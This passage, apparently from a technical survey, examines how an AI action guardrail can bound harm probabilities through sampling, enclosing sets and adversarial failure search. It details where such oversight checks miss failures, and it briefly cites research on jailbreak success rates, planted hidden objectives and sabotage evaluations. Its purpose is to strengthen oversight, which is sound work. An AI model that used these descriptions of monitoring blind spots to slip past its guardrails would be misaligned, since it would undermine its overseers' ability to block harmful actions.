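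The Scientist AI guardrail needs particular care because it compares the risk of releasing an output with the risk of withholding it. Adding 0.0001 only to the risk of release would raise the log-odds of even a harmless action by about 4.6, enough to block it at the limit used earlier. Adding 0.0001 to both risks would cut the rise in log-odds for the deletion from 6.8 to 2.3, and the guardrail would approve it even after finding B. Bengio and colleagues already apply a small floor to both risks by keeping every probability at least ε away from 0 and 1, which avoids infinite log-odds. Developers would have to set ε far below any risk they wanted the guardrail to detect.

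One objection is that taking such small probabilities seriously would forbid almost any action, as long as someone claimed it could do enough harm. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) discusses this problem, known as Pascal's mugging, and replies that the claimed probabilities of an AI disaster are far from tiny. That reply does not help a guardrail decide whether to allow a file to be renamed. Ord and colleagues give a better reply for such cases. There is no plausible way that dropping a pencil could destroy the world, so not dropping it seems just as likely to do so, and the two risks cancel out. The same is true of renaming most files, but not of deleting a database, because databases often have users that nobody remembers, and deleting one can cut them off while leaving it in place cannot.

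## Upper bounds that count unexplored regions as possible failures

Setting a floor means guessing how much harm a missed region could do. A guardrail can avoid the guess by counting every region as a failure until it has evidence that the region is safe. Its estimated probability of harm starts at 1 and falls as the guardrail checks more cases, so it rejects the action if it has checked too few.

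This works because a set certain to contain the whole failure region is at least as probable as failure. The set may also include harmless cases, which loosen the bound but do not invalidate it.

Suppose the guardrail has examined only theory A, and knows that A's posterior is 0.999. It counts the other 0.001 as certain harm:

0.999 × 0.000001 + 0.001 × 1 ≈ 0.001

This is ten times C, so the guardrail rejects the deletion without having found theory B. It would also reject the deletion if all the unexamined theories were harmless.

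*How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (Ray and Thakkar, 2026) applies this accounting to ordinary software. In its example, a safety monitor receives small numbers far more often than large ones. A solver proves with a single query that the monitor works for every input below 50, which covers 99.43 per cent of use. It cannot settle the remaining inputs, so the failure probability is at most 0.0057. The paper's tool then samples only inputs of 50 or more, which plain sampling would draw about once in 175 tries. On programs whose rare failures lay in a few regions, the tool needed up to a hundred times fewer runs than plain sampling. The tool needs the program's code and the distribution of its inputs. Operations that the solver can't handle stay unresolved, which loosens the bound but keeps it valid.

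*Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2024) similarly refines upper and lower bounds on the probability that a neural network produces a given output.

### A two-dimensional example

Many simulators are too complicated for a solver, so the tester has to assume something about the shape of the failure region. Suppose a server's traffic and memory use each range from 0 to 1, and every combination is equally likely. The server fails when the two add up to more than 1.8. The failure region is a triangle with an area of 0.02, so the failure probability is 0.02.

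The tester does not know this, but does know that extra traffic or memory use never helps the server. If the server survives one combination, it will survive any other that is no higher on either measure. Each safe test therefore shows that a whole rectangle of combinations is safe, and the upper bound is the area outside all the rectangles.

| Safe tests (traffic, memory) | Area cleared | Upper bound |
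|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 |
| (0.9, 0.9) | 0.81 | 0.19 |
| Add (0.8, 1) | 0.89 | 0.11 |
| Add (1, 0.8) | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| Add (0.85, 0.95) and (0.95, 0.85) | 0.975 | 0.025 |

Five tests give a bound a quarter above the true value. Five random tests without a failure would give a 95 per cent upper confidence limit of 45 per cent. This comparison slightly overstates the method's advantage, because its five tests lie on the edge of the failure region, where a safe result rules out failures over the largest area.

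Now suppose the server also has a bug that shuts it down when traffic and memory use are both below 0.1. This raises the failure probability from 0.02 to 0.03. The bound of 0.025 is now too low, and further tests near the top corner would lower it towards 0.02. The tester never tried the idle corner, and counted it as safe only by assuming that less traffic is always safer.

### Learning an enclosing set

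Arief, Huang and colleagues (2021) combine this assumption, which they call orthogonal monotonicity, with importance sampling in *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation*. Their method, Deep-PrAE, first collects safe and failing cases with any existing sampler, even one that misses some failures. It then trains a neural network to separate the two and adjusts the network's cutoff until everything labeled safe lies inside the rectangles that safe tests have cleared. Everything the network does not label safe forms the enclosing set.

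The second stage estimates the probability of that set. Because the network defines the set exactly, an optimizer can find the most likely point in each part of it, and some of the samples can be drawn around those points. This wouldn't work on the true failure region, because its shape is unknown. The rectangles alone would also give a valid enclosing set, but their jagged edge produces many unnecessary points to sample around. In a two-dimensional test, the rectangles produced 64 such points, while the network produced two, the correct number.

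The usual standard for such an estimator, an efficiency certificate, requires the estimate to be close to the truth in both directions. Arief and colleagues relax it to rule out only underestimates:

P(estimate < (1 − ε) × true probability) ≤ δ

If p is the failure probability, the number of draws needed grows with a power of log(1/p) instead of with 1/p. A poorly trained network makes the bound looser, but the bound is still valid.

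The two-dimensional test had a true failure probability as low as 4.1 × 10^−24, and each method used 30,000 draws. A simple importance sampler found only one of the two main failure points. Its estimate was about 50 per cent too low, although its reported relative error was below 5 per cent. A splitting method's estimates were 30 to 40 per cent too low. Deep-PrAE's upper bound stayed above the true value, even though its first stage used draws from the sampler that had missed a failure point.

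Arief and colleagues also simulated a self-driving car following a human driver for a minute. They report that Deep-PrAE could check in about 400 seconds, using 1,000 runs, whether the crash rate was below 10^−8, compared with 3.7 months for plain sampling. This result is harder to judge because plain sampling never produced a crash, so there was no true value to compare with the bound. They also describe the driving problem as only close to monotonic, so the guarantee does not strictly apply.

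### Bounds from smoothness and surrogate models

Smoothness can replace monotonicity. Bousquet (2024), in *Computing conservative probabilities of rare events with surrogates*, describes a method for systems with a safety score that signals failure when it drops below a limit. If the score cannot change by more than L per unit of distance, one test at the centre of a cube of inputs can clear the whole cube, provided the score there exceeds the limit by more than L times half the cube's width. The method splits undecided cubes into smaller ones and counts any that remain undecided as failures. If the developer sets L too low, the method will clear cubes that contain failures.

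With d variables, halving the gap between the upper and lower bounds takes up to 2^(d − 1) times as many tests, which is twice as many for two variables and 512 times as many for ten. No method that assumes only smoothness can do better in general.

Methods that assume monotonicity have the same difficulty. Bousquet reports the following gaps after 200 steps of one such method, for a true failure probability of 0.0005.

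| Variables | Gap between the bounds, as a multiple of the true probability |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 2.65 |
| 4 | 8.59 |

With four variables, the upper bound was about nine times the true probability. That error could be tolerable in a guardrail, since it would cause wrongful rejections only of actions with a harm probability between about C/9 and C. But an action's safety may depend on thousands of variables.

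When each simulation takes a lot of computation, engineers often train a faster surrogate model to imitate the simulator. Bousquet discusses lowering the surrogate's safety scores until none is higher than the simulator's on a set of test cases. With n test cases, the share of new cases on which the surrogate's score is still too high is then less than (6/n) × ln(n/0.05), with 95 per cent confidence. A guardrail would have to count that share as possible failures. Getting this bound below 0.0001 could take about a million runs of the real simulator, far more than the 30,000 failure-free draws that the rule of three requires.

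A surrogate with uncertainty estimates can give a much tighter upper bound. In *Bounding rare event probabilities in computer experiments*, Auffray, Barbillon and Marin (2011) run the real simulator on a sample from the set of inputs that the surrogate places within three standard deviations of failure, then add an allowance for failures outside that set. In a test with a true probability of 0.000472 and 100 simulator runs, the best version gave a median upper bound of 0.00063 at 98 per cent confidence, and its bound was above the true value in all 100 repetitions. Plain sampling would usually find no failures in 100 runs, which gives an upper bound of 0.038.

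The allowance is reliable only if the surrogate estimates its own errors accurately. Auffray and colleagues also studied whether a load released from an aircraft might hit the aircraft, a problem with 26 uncertain variables. The simulator's results fell outside the surrogate's three-standard-deviation range about 5 per cent of the time, instead of the expected 0.27 per cent. A surrogate that underestimates its errors in this way can make the allowance, and therefore the bound, too small.

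### A guarantee in the wrong direction

A one-sided guarantee protects a guardrail only if it limits underestimates. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *SCARCE*, offer one that limits overestimates. SCARCE is a splitting method, like GA-AMLS, and keeps roughly the tenth of its samples closest to failure at each level. It measures closeness using a neural network's internal representations, so nobody has to write a formula for it. The cascade can stop at any level, and with probability at least 1 − δ,

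estimate ≤ (true probability of reaching that level) / δ

Rearranging this gives a lower bound on the true probability of δ times the estimate. If δ is 0.05 and the estimate is 0.000001, the true probability is at least 0.00000005, but it could still be 0.9. A program that always printed zero would satisfy the same inequality. An appendix to the paper nevertheless calls the estimate "a statistically valid upper bound".

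Stopping early can still underestimate the probability of failure, even though each level contains all the later ones and is therefore at least as probable. If every failure lay inside the level reached, that level would be an enclosing set, but the guarantee would still allow the estimate of its probability to be far too low.

SCARCE's estimates were accurate in Wang and colleagues' image tests. Plain sampling, with a million queries per image, gave an average probability of 0.004026 that noise would make a classifier misread a handwritten digit. The five best versions of SCARCE gave estimates between 0.004016 and 0.004031, using about 660,000 to 715,000 queries per image.

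Wang and colleagues also estimated how often jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a chat model's safety training) would succeed. SCARCE's estimates were within 2.6 per cent of the reference values on average, although those values were uncertain by about 28 per cent. When the style of attack changed, the old calibration made the estimate 42 per cent too low. Recalibrating on labelled examples of the new attack cut the error to about 3 per cent, but a guardrail would have no such examples of an unforeseen danger.

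### Keeping every region reachable

Defensive sampling protects importance sampling against missed regions. The sampler takes a share s of its draws from the original distribution and aims the rest at suspected failures. Every case then has at least s times its original chance of appearing, so no draw can have a weight above 1/s.

In the earlier bell-curve example, a sampler aimed at the upper failure region had almost no chance of reaching the lower one. If half the draws came from the original curve, the chance would rise to about 0.000014 per draw, and no weight could exceed 2. A run of 1,000 draws would still miss the lower region about 99 per cent of the time, but a long enough run would probably find it.

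*Safe Cross-Entropy-Based Importance Sampling for Rare Event Simulations* (Gao and Karniadakis, 2025) describes a related method, in which a sampler learns in rounds of 1,000 draws. The sampler starts with a heavy-tailed distribution, which often produces extreme cases, and gradually switches to a narrower one fitted to the failures found so far. Gao and Karniadakis tested it on a two-dimensional problem with three failure regions, one of them easy to overlook. At the hardest setting, the sampler's average estimate was off by 8.4 per cent. The standard method was off by 24 per cent with three components in its sampling distribution and 31 per cent with six, which they attribute to its missing the third region.

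The version with the 24 per cent error was also the most consistent. Its estimates varied by 7 per cent across 50 repetitions, compared with 15 per cent for the new method, so a developer who chose between the methods by consistency would have picked the wrong one.

The final estimate comes from the last round, when the heavy-tailed share has fallen almost to zero. If the early rounds miss a region, the last round is unlikely to find it, and the method gives no confidence limit that accounts for missed regions.

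### Certifying a bound with defensive sampling

A fixed share of original draws makes such a limit possible. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, derive one that allows for both the failures found and those that the sampler may have missed. Each draw scores its weight if it fails and zero otherwise. If N draws have an average score Z and a variance V, then with confidence 1 − β the failure probability is at most

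Z + √(2V × ln(2/β) / N) + 7 × ln(2/β) / (3s(N − 1))

If the sampler finds no failures, the first two terms are zero but the third remains. The rule of three gives a simpler limit for this case. Each draw has at least s times the original chance of failing, so the 95 per cent upper limit on the original chance is 3/(sN). The table shows how many draws without a failure it takes for each limit to reach C = 0.0001.

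| Share from the original distribution (s) | Largest possible weight | Draws needed, rule of three | Draws needed, Dietrich and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 30,000 | 86,000 |
| 85% | 1.2 | 35,000 | 101,000 |
| 50% | 2 | 60,000 | 172,000 |
| 10% | 10 | 300,000 | 861,000 |

Aiming draws at suspected failures therefore increases the number of draws needed to certify a run that finds no failures. Aiming helps when the sampler finds the main failures, because the scores then vary less and the second term shrinks. Even then, certifying a probability near 10^−24 is infeasible, because the third term would require more than 10^24 draws. Deep-PrAE could bound a probability that small because monotonicity ruled out failures in most of the space without sampling it.

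Dietrich and colleagues certify sets of starting states from which a controller should keep a system safe. Their method first searches for the region where failures are likely, then draws some of its samples there. For a simulated quadrotor drone, the region it found did not include all the failures. The method took 85 per cent of its million samples from the original distribution and gave an upper bound of 0.0138 on the failure probability, with a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong. The true probability was about 0.0137, and ordinary sampling with the same number of draws gave a bound of 0.0143.

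The bound covers regions that the search missed, because the original draws can still reach them. A missed region with a probability of 0.00005 would appear about 42 times among 850,000 original draws. With only 1,000 draws in total, it would probably not appear, but the third term alone would then make the bound about 4 per cent.

This protection covers only starting states inside the set, drawn from the distribution that Dietrich and colleagues specified. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), a proposal for certifying AI systems under regulation, likewise limits its certificate to a domain of inputs fixed in advance, and the system needs a separate check during use to detect inputs outside that domain.

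For a guardrail that samples theories, the original distribution is the posterior. If the guardrail's sampler cannot draw B, the draws meant to come from the posterior will also omit B, and the bound will not cover it.

### What could enclose an open-ended set of theories

The prior might serve as the known distribution. If the prior probabilities of all theories add up to 1, subtracting those of the theories a guardrail has examined gives the total prior probability of the rest, even if their contents are unknown.

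Zaiser, Murawski and Ong (2024), in *Guaranteed Bounds on Posterior Distributions of Discrete Probabilistic Programs with Loops*, compute bounds this way for programs that make random choices. They run a loop a fixed number of times, then treat the remaining probability as possibly belonging to any outcome. In one of their examples, someone throws a die until it shows a six, and every throw turns out to be even. We can use the method to bound the chance that this took more than five throws. The probability of finishing within five throws, all of them even, is about 0.249. The probability that the first five throws are all twos and fours is about 0.0041. If every such run went on to finish with only even throws, the chance would be 0.0041 / (0.249 + 0.0041), so the upper bound is about 1.6 per cent. The exact answer is 0.4 per cent.

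For theories, let r be the total prior of those the guardrail has not examined. In the worst case, they all predicted the data perfectly. Their share of the posterior is then at most

r / (r + E)

where E adds up, over the examined theories, each one's prior multiplied by the probability it gave to the data.

This bound can get worse as data accumulate. Suppose a 30-day log contains reads on three days, and theory A, with a prior of 0.5, puts the probability of a read at 0.1 each day. A gives that exact log a probability of 0.000058, but an unexamined theory might have predicted every date correctly. For the unexamined theories to have less than C of the posterior, r would therefore have to be below about 3 in a billion. With a year of logs and 36 reads, r would have to be below 10^−55.

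The guardrail could use a coarser summary of the log. Under A, "three reads in 30 days" has a probability of about 0.24, and "36 reads in a year" about 0.07. r would then only have to be below about 0.00001 and 0.000003, respectively. But the guardrail would be ignoring the dates, and reads on the last day of every month would be a strong sign of a billing system.

A bound too loose to approve an action can still reveal a faulty sampler. *Guaranteed Bounds for Posterior Inference in Universal Probabilistic Programming* (2022) gives an example in which one sampler's results fell outside the guaranteed bounds and another's fell within them. According to Zaiser and colleagues, the faulty results came from Pyro, a widely available inference tool, which seems to be written as if every run of a program makes the same number of random choices.

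Monotonicity might hold between actions. If a company blocks all access to the database for three months and nothing breaks, deleting the database would probably not break anything that runs at least once every three months, but a yearly billing job could still fail. A smaller action can also do more harm than a larger one. Deleting the whole customer table would stop billing at once, and someone would notice, while deleting half of it might cause wrong invoices to go out for months.

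The most practical option may be to build the enclosing set into the system. If the database accepts connections only from listed programs, every program that reads it directly must be on the list. The guardrail can treat each one as dependent on the database until someone shows otherwise. It would then block the deletion because the billing system is on the list, even if its sampler never generated a theory about billing. But the list would not include a law that requires the company to keep the records.

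## Searching for failures before approving an action

A sampler mostly draws cases in which the action does no harm. An adversarial failure search instead uses an optimiser to look for the harmful cases. The optimiser picks a set of circumstances, simulates the action in them, and uses the result to choose what to try next. For the deletion, it might vary which programs read the database, how often they run and whether anyone has kept a backup.

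### The worst case and the likeliest failure

A search with no limits on the scenarios it can propose will nearly always find some way for an action to do harm. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of an oncoming car that swerves into a vehicle's lane at the last moment. No driver could avoid that collision, so a tester can make almost any self-driving car crash in simulation. Likewise, a guardrail that blocked every action for which such a search found a harmful scenario would block nearly every action, including routine ones such as renaming a file.

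Suppose a search for the worst case finds that the database might hold a hospital's only record of its patients' drug allergies. The probability of this is one in a trillion, and deleting the record would certainly do harm, so the scenario adds 10^−12 to the harm probability, a hundred-millionth of C. The billing system adds 0.0009, or nine times C, but the search would miss it because wrong invoices are less serious than deaths. Even if losing the allergy records were a million times as bad as the wrong invoices, the billing failure would account for 900 times as much expected loss.

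A guardrail therefore needs to find the most likely failure or, if harms differ in severity, the one with the largest product of probability and severity. A pessimistic guardrail searches for a worst case, called the cautious theory, but only among the theories in the plausible set.

### Adaptive stress testing

Lee and colleagues' method, adaptive stress testing, looks for the likeliest failure in a simulator. An optimiser controls the random events, such as another pilot's turns, and learns from the score of each simulated run:

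score = sum of ln(probability of each event) + R if the run ends in failure, or − d if it does not

The miss distance, d, measures how close the run came to a failure, which guides the optimiser before it has found one. R is large enough that finding a failure takes priority. Among failures, the most likely one scores highest, because adding logarithms is the same as multiplying probabilities. A collision that requires three events with a probability of 0.1 each scores R − 6.9, while one that requires a single one-in-a-million event scores R − 13.8.

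The most likely sequence of events may not belong to the most likely kind of failure. Suppose deleting the database can break billing in 1,000 slightly different ways, each with a probability of 10^−6, and can break an old report in one way, with a probability of 10^−5. A search for the most likely sequence will return the broken report, although a billing failure is 100 times as probable.

Lee and colleagues tested prototypes of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. They searched 100 encounters between two aircraft, starting from positions likely to lead to trouble, and found a near collision in 18. Random sampling found none with any amount of computing they tried. However, the simulator's events were continuous, so each near collision had only a probability density, such as 5.3 × 10^−18. To compare a failure like this with C, a guardrail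 would have to add up the density over all similar paths.

The researchers also ran two simulators side by side to find encounters in which ACAS X failed and its predecessor did not. A search of 2,700 encounters found 10 such failures, compared with 22 when they searched for encounters in which only the predecessor failed. A guardrail could use the same technique to compare taking an action with not taking it, much as the Scientist AI rule does, which would exclude harms that would have happened anyway.

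A search returns only the most likely failure it has found so far. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) reports that deep reinforcement learning found failures that were more likely than those found by the kind of tree search Lee and colleagues used. A guardrail that relied on the tree search would have underestimated the risk.

### Learning from the failures of weaker agents

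For many harms, there is no useful measure of how close an action came to causing them. A billing system either loses its data or it doesn't, so the optimiser gets no guidance until it has found a failure. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) addressed this in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* by learning from weaker agents.

One of Uesato and colleagues' agents controlled a simulated humanoid that had to stay on its feet. After 300,000 training episodes, it fell about once every 110,000 episodes, which gave far too few falls to learn from. Earlier versions had fallen much more often, so they trained a network on those falls to predict the chance of falling from each starting position. They then tested the final agent from the positions the network rated most dangerous. They did the same for an agent that drove a simulated car, counting any collision with a wall as a failure.

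| Task | Episodes with ordinary testing | Episodes with the failure predictor | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find one failure, driving | 1,000 | 5 | 198-fold |
| Find one failure, humanoid | 110,000 | 33 | 3,100-fold |
| Estimate the failure rate, driving | 11,000 | 750 | 14-fold |
| Estimate the failure rate, humanoid | 510,000 | 15,000 | 34-fold |

The figures for finding a failure are medians over five agents. The figures for estimating the failure rate are the numbers of episodes needed to get within a factor of three of the true rate 95 per cent of the time. The reduction is much smaller for estimation because a search has to find only one failure, while an estimate has to include all the important kinds of failure in the right proportions.

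Uesato and colleagues also compared 50 versions of the humanoid agent. Ordinary testing found no failures in 36 of them, so it gave no way to choose among those 36. The failure predictor helped them select a version more than three times as reliable as the one they would have chosen with ordinary testing.

The method assumes that the final agent fails in ways related to its predecessors' failures. But training may have removed exactly the failures that the weaker agents had and left others in place. Uesato and colleagues saw this happen with a simpler search that only retried starting positions from past failures. The search tried all of these positions on one humanoid agent and found no failures, although the agent still fell from other positions. Language model estimators that sample from less safe versions of a model depend on a similar assumption.

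### Generative models that propose failures

Language models can now propose the circumstances to test. *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character* (Rahn, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes two methods of searching for categories of realistic user requests that lead a chat model to break its rules of conduct. One category was questions in Chinese about future technology that ask for a sequential list. These questions made a model more likely to predict that AI would rule humanity. Across seven models and 12 rules, the two methods found categories that led to worse behavior than those found by random search with the same number of requests.

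A category's score measures how badly the model's answers break a rule on average. A developer would also need to know how common the category is to find how much it adds to the total risk. If one request in 100,000 belongs to the category and 20 per cent of those requests lead to a violation, the category adds 0.000002 to the total risk.

Bloom, a tool from the AI company Anthropic, likewise generates scenarios and reports the share of runs that score at least 7 out of 10 for a behaviour such as sabotage. This share equals the rate in real use only if the scenarios are representative of that use. The non-profit lab Transluce trains agents to write realistic prompts that bring out a given behaviour. According to its entry in 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent*, it uses them to set a lower bound on how often the behaviour occurs.

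Other search programs learn to generate failures for machines. Wang, Schlichting and Kochenderfer (2025), in *Robust Planning for Autonomous Vehicles with Diffusion-Based Failure Samplers*, built one that runs before each decision, as a guardrail's search would have to. It uses a diffusion model, a network that turns random noise into realistic samples. Given another car's position and speed at a crossroads, the model generates sensor errors that could cause a collision. The self-driving car then plans a route that stays as far as possible from the other car in all the simulated near misses and collisions. In 130,000 simulated crossings, this planner had 11 collisions, compared with 29 for a standard controller.

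### What a search result proves

If circumstances with probability q lead to harm with probability h, the action's harm probability is at least q × h, even if the search has missed other failures. The guardrail can add these products for failures that cannot happen together and reject the action as soon as the sum exceeds C. Finding theory B is enough to reject the deletion, because 0.001 × 0.9 is nine times C.

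This lower bound depends on knowing q. Given the evidence, A is 999 times as probable as B, but B's posterior also depends on theories that nobody has examined. For the deletion to be safe enough, harmless unexamined theories would have to hold about 89 per cent of the posterior. A guardrail that rejects the deletion is therefore unlikely to be wrong.

A search that finds no failures does not by itself put an upper bound on the probability of failure. In the other 82 aircraft encounters, Lee and colleagues could not tell whether a near collision was impossible or the search had missed it. The rule of three, which gives a 95% upper bound of about 3/n after n trials without a failure, does not apply because it assumes independent random trials, and an optimiser guided this search.

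A search that finds no failure is informative if the developer knows s, the chance that the search finds a failure when the action is dangerous. The developer can then use Bayes' rule to calculate what share of the proposals that pass the search are dangerous, as with the guardrail's approvals.

Suppose an agent has learned to propose actions like the deletion half the time, and the search raises no false alarms. If the search finds 50 per cent of the failures, a third of the proposals that pass it are dangerous, and the average harm probability of those that pass is 0.0003, three times C. If it finds 90 per cent, 9 per cent of the proposals that pass are dangerous, and the average is about 0.00008. The guardrail can approve the proposals that pass only if the search finds at least 88 per cent of the failures.

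Bengio and colleagues propose a search for dangerous Predictors, which has the same limit. It could refute their claim that these Predictors are rare but could not prove it. To certify the claim, they propose using structural arguments or calibrated sampling of Predictors with similar training losses. They suggest borrowing methods from statistical physics that estimate how many states a system has at each energy level.

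### Turning a search into an estimate

Uesato and colleagues use reweighting to turn their search into an estimate of the failure rate. They draw a situation x from the original distribution and accept it for testing with probability √f(x), where f(x) is the network's predicted chance of failure. They prove that the square root gives the least variance if the predictions are correct. The estimate is

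failure rate ≈ (average of √f over all situations) × (average over tests of failure / √f(x))

where "failure" is 1 if the test fails and 0 otherwise.

Suppose an agent wants to restart a server, and traffic is heavy in one situation in 10,000. The network predicts a 0.25 chance of harm during heavy traffic and a one-in-a-million chance the rest of the time. The average of √f is then about 0.00105. In 1,000 tests, about 48 are during heavy traffic, and about 12 of those fail. Each failure counts as 0.00105 / 0.5, or 0.0021, so the estimate is 12 × 0.0021 / 1,000, or about 0.000025. This matches heavy traffic's contribution to the overall probability of harm, 0.25 / 10,000, and is a quarter of C.

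Now suppose the network has missed a second danger. In another one in 10,000 situations, a backup is running and restarting the server does harm 90 per cent of the time. The true harm probability is about 0.000115, just above C. But the network rates these situations as safe, so about 92 per cent of runs of 1,000 tests include no backup failure and still give an estimate of around 0.000025. The dozen traffic failures make this estimate look well supported. 1,000 ordinary draws would probably have included no failures, and the rule of three would have given an upper limit of 0.3 per cent, 30 times C.

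Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates will often be too low if the network underestimates the danger of some situations, though networks trained on weaker agents tend to overestimate it. The researchers argue that their results show good coverage of failures, because missing an important kind would have made the estimates erratic. Their stronger evidence is a comparison with failure rates from millions of ordinary episodes, but it allowed errors of up to a factor of three, so an estimate that left out nearly two-thirds of the risk would have passed.

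A learned sampler can settle on one failure region during training. Wang and colleagues first tried to train a single model for cars coming from all four directions. Collisions with cars from the north were much more common, so they dominated the training data, and the model overlooked collisions from the other directions. Training a separate model for each direction solved the problem, but only because the researchers already knew there were four directions. *Enhanced Importance Sampling through Latent Space Exploration in Normalizing Flows* (2025) illustrates a different problem, in which a sampler aimed at two separate failure regions wastes many draws on the safe area between them.

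### Measuring what a search misses

A developer can estimate s by planting failures and counting how many the search finds. *Vulnerability Forecasting* (2020) describes this approach for security testing. *AuditBench* (2026) applies it to language models, planting hidden behaviours and comparing how well auditing tools work across behaviours and training methods. In an earlier exercise that *AuditBench* cites, three of four human teams found a planted objective. With only four trials, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 19 to 99 per cent. A search would have to find all of 24 planted failures to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that it finds at least 88 per cent of failures.

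This method assumes that real failures are as easy to find as planted ones, but planted ones may be easier. A developer who thinks to plant a billing system that reads the database has probably also thought to tell the search to look for one.

Capture–recapture needs no planted failures. Biologists use it to count animals by tagging one sample and checking how many tagged animals turn up in a second. If two searches find n₁ and n₂ failures, with n₁₂ in common, the estimated total is

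N ≈ n₁ × n₂ / n₁₂

If one search finds 20 failures, another finds 15, and 10 are the same, the estimated total is 30. The searches have found 25 different failures, so about five remain. *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) lists software faults among the method's uses and states the method's main assumption, that every member of the population is equally likely to be found.

Failures rarely satisfy this assumption. Suppose each search has a 90 per cent chance of finding each of 20 easy failures and a 5 per cent chance of finding each of 80 hard ones. Each search will find about 22 failures, with about 16 in common, so the estimated total is about 30. The developer would conclude that only two or three remain unfound, when about 72 do.

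The searches must also be independent. Two searches that use the same language model to propose failures might each find 20, with 19 in common. The estimated total is then 21, the number already found, even if both searches missed the same 100 others.

Spring (2023), in *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems*, doubts that counting undiscovered vulnerabilities in software makes sense, because there are always more to find. What counts as a vulnerability also depends on an organisation's security policy, which can change. A guardrail can avoid part of this objection because it needs the total probability of the missing failures, which can be small even if their number is unlimited. However, capture–recapture estimates the number of missing failures rather than their total probability.

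A third approach spreads out the search. Helal and Elvira (2026), in *Repulsive normalizing flow mixtures for adaptive importance sampling*, train several samplers together and penalize overlap between them. The method uses defensive sampling only during training, so the final estimate will probably miss any region that training missed.

*Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications* (2026) tested five applications and found that diversified search covered more types of failure in all five but found fewer failures in total. That trade is usually worth making for a guardrail, since a tenth example of a broken report adds little information. But diversity helps only if the measure of difference separates the failures that matter. A search that compares wording might count ten descriptions of the same broken report as ten different failures. Diversity also doesn't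 provide a value for s, so a search that finds no failures still gives no upper bound.

### Searching quickly enough to be useful

Wang and colleagues' first diffusion model took 25 seconds to generate 1,000 samples, too slow for a moving car. They trained a second model to imitate it in one step instead of 1,000, which cut the time to 0.28 seconds. To see what the faster model missed, they compared both with about 5,000 collisions from 800 million ordinary simulations that took three weeks to run. Coverage, which has a maximum of 1, measures how much of the variety in those collisions a model reproduces.

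| Direction of the other car | Coverage, 1,000-step model | Coverage, one-step model |
|---|---|---|
| East | 0.78 | 0.58 |
| West | 0.43 | 0.31 |
| North | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| South | 0.80 | 0.74 |

Coverage fell in every direction, while the share of samples that ended in a collision rose. For cars from the north, that share rose from 0.5 to 2.3 per cent. A developer who judged the models by how often they found a failure would therefore have preferred the one that missed more kinds of failure. *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) describes a similar trade-off, in which a model has a lower collision rate but covers more types of failure.

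A search is more worthwhile when the other checks let through a larger share of proposals that should be blocked. Suppose 1 per cent of the proposals that reach the search are like the deletion, and the guardrail would otherwise approve them all. Blocking one saves 8b, so a search that catches 90 per cent of them saves 0.072b per proposal. It is worth running only if the resources it uses are worth less than about 7 per cent of the benefit of a typical action. If half the proposals are like the deletion, the search saves 3.6b per proposal. A guardrail could therefore skip the search for file renames and reserve it for permanent deletions, or for agents whose proposals it has often rejected.

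### When the searcher and the guardrail share a world model

A search can find only failures that its simulator can produce. Lee and colleagues list sensor noise among the reasons why no system can eliminate near collisions, but their simulator's sensors had no noise, so the search could not find failures that noise causes. The simulated pilots also obeyed every instruction perfectly after a fixed delay. Other omissions made the simulator too pessimistic. For example, real pilots receive early warnings about nearby traffic, which the simulator left out, so sudden swerves towards another aircraft are even rarer in reality than in the model.

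In Wang and colleagues' experiment, the failure sampler and the final test used the same model of how the other car drives, so the fall from 29 collisions to 11 does not show how the method would perform with drivers who behave differently. *AutoODD* (2025) uses a language model to propose tests for robots and keep track of where it is still uncertain. A human expert defines which situations it may explore, so its map of failures will not include dangers outside that range, however thorough the search is.

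A guardrail and the search for failures can share a blind spot. A search that used the Scientist AI's Explainer would miss any failure the Explainer never proposes. A search that used a different language model, or a list of past accidents, might find those failures, and the Predictor could then estimate their probability.

The search may find a failure that the guardrail still dismisses because the Predictor underestimates its probability. For example, the Predictor might put the probability that a billing system reads from the database at 10^−9 instead of 0.001. Searching longer would not help, because the guardrail would judge every result with the same mistaken estimate. But once the search has found this possible failure, someone can check outside the model whether the billing system reads from the database. If the system's configuration file lists the database, the guardrail can reject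 the deletion, however low the Predictor's estimate was.
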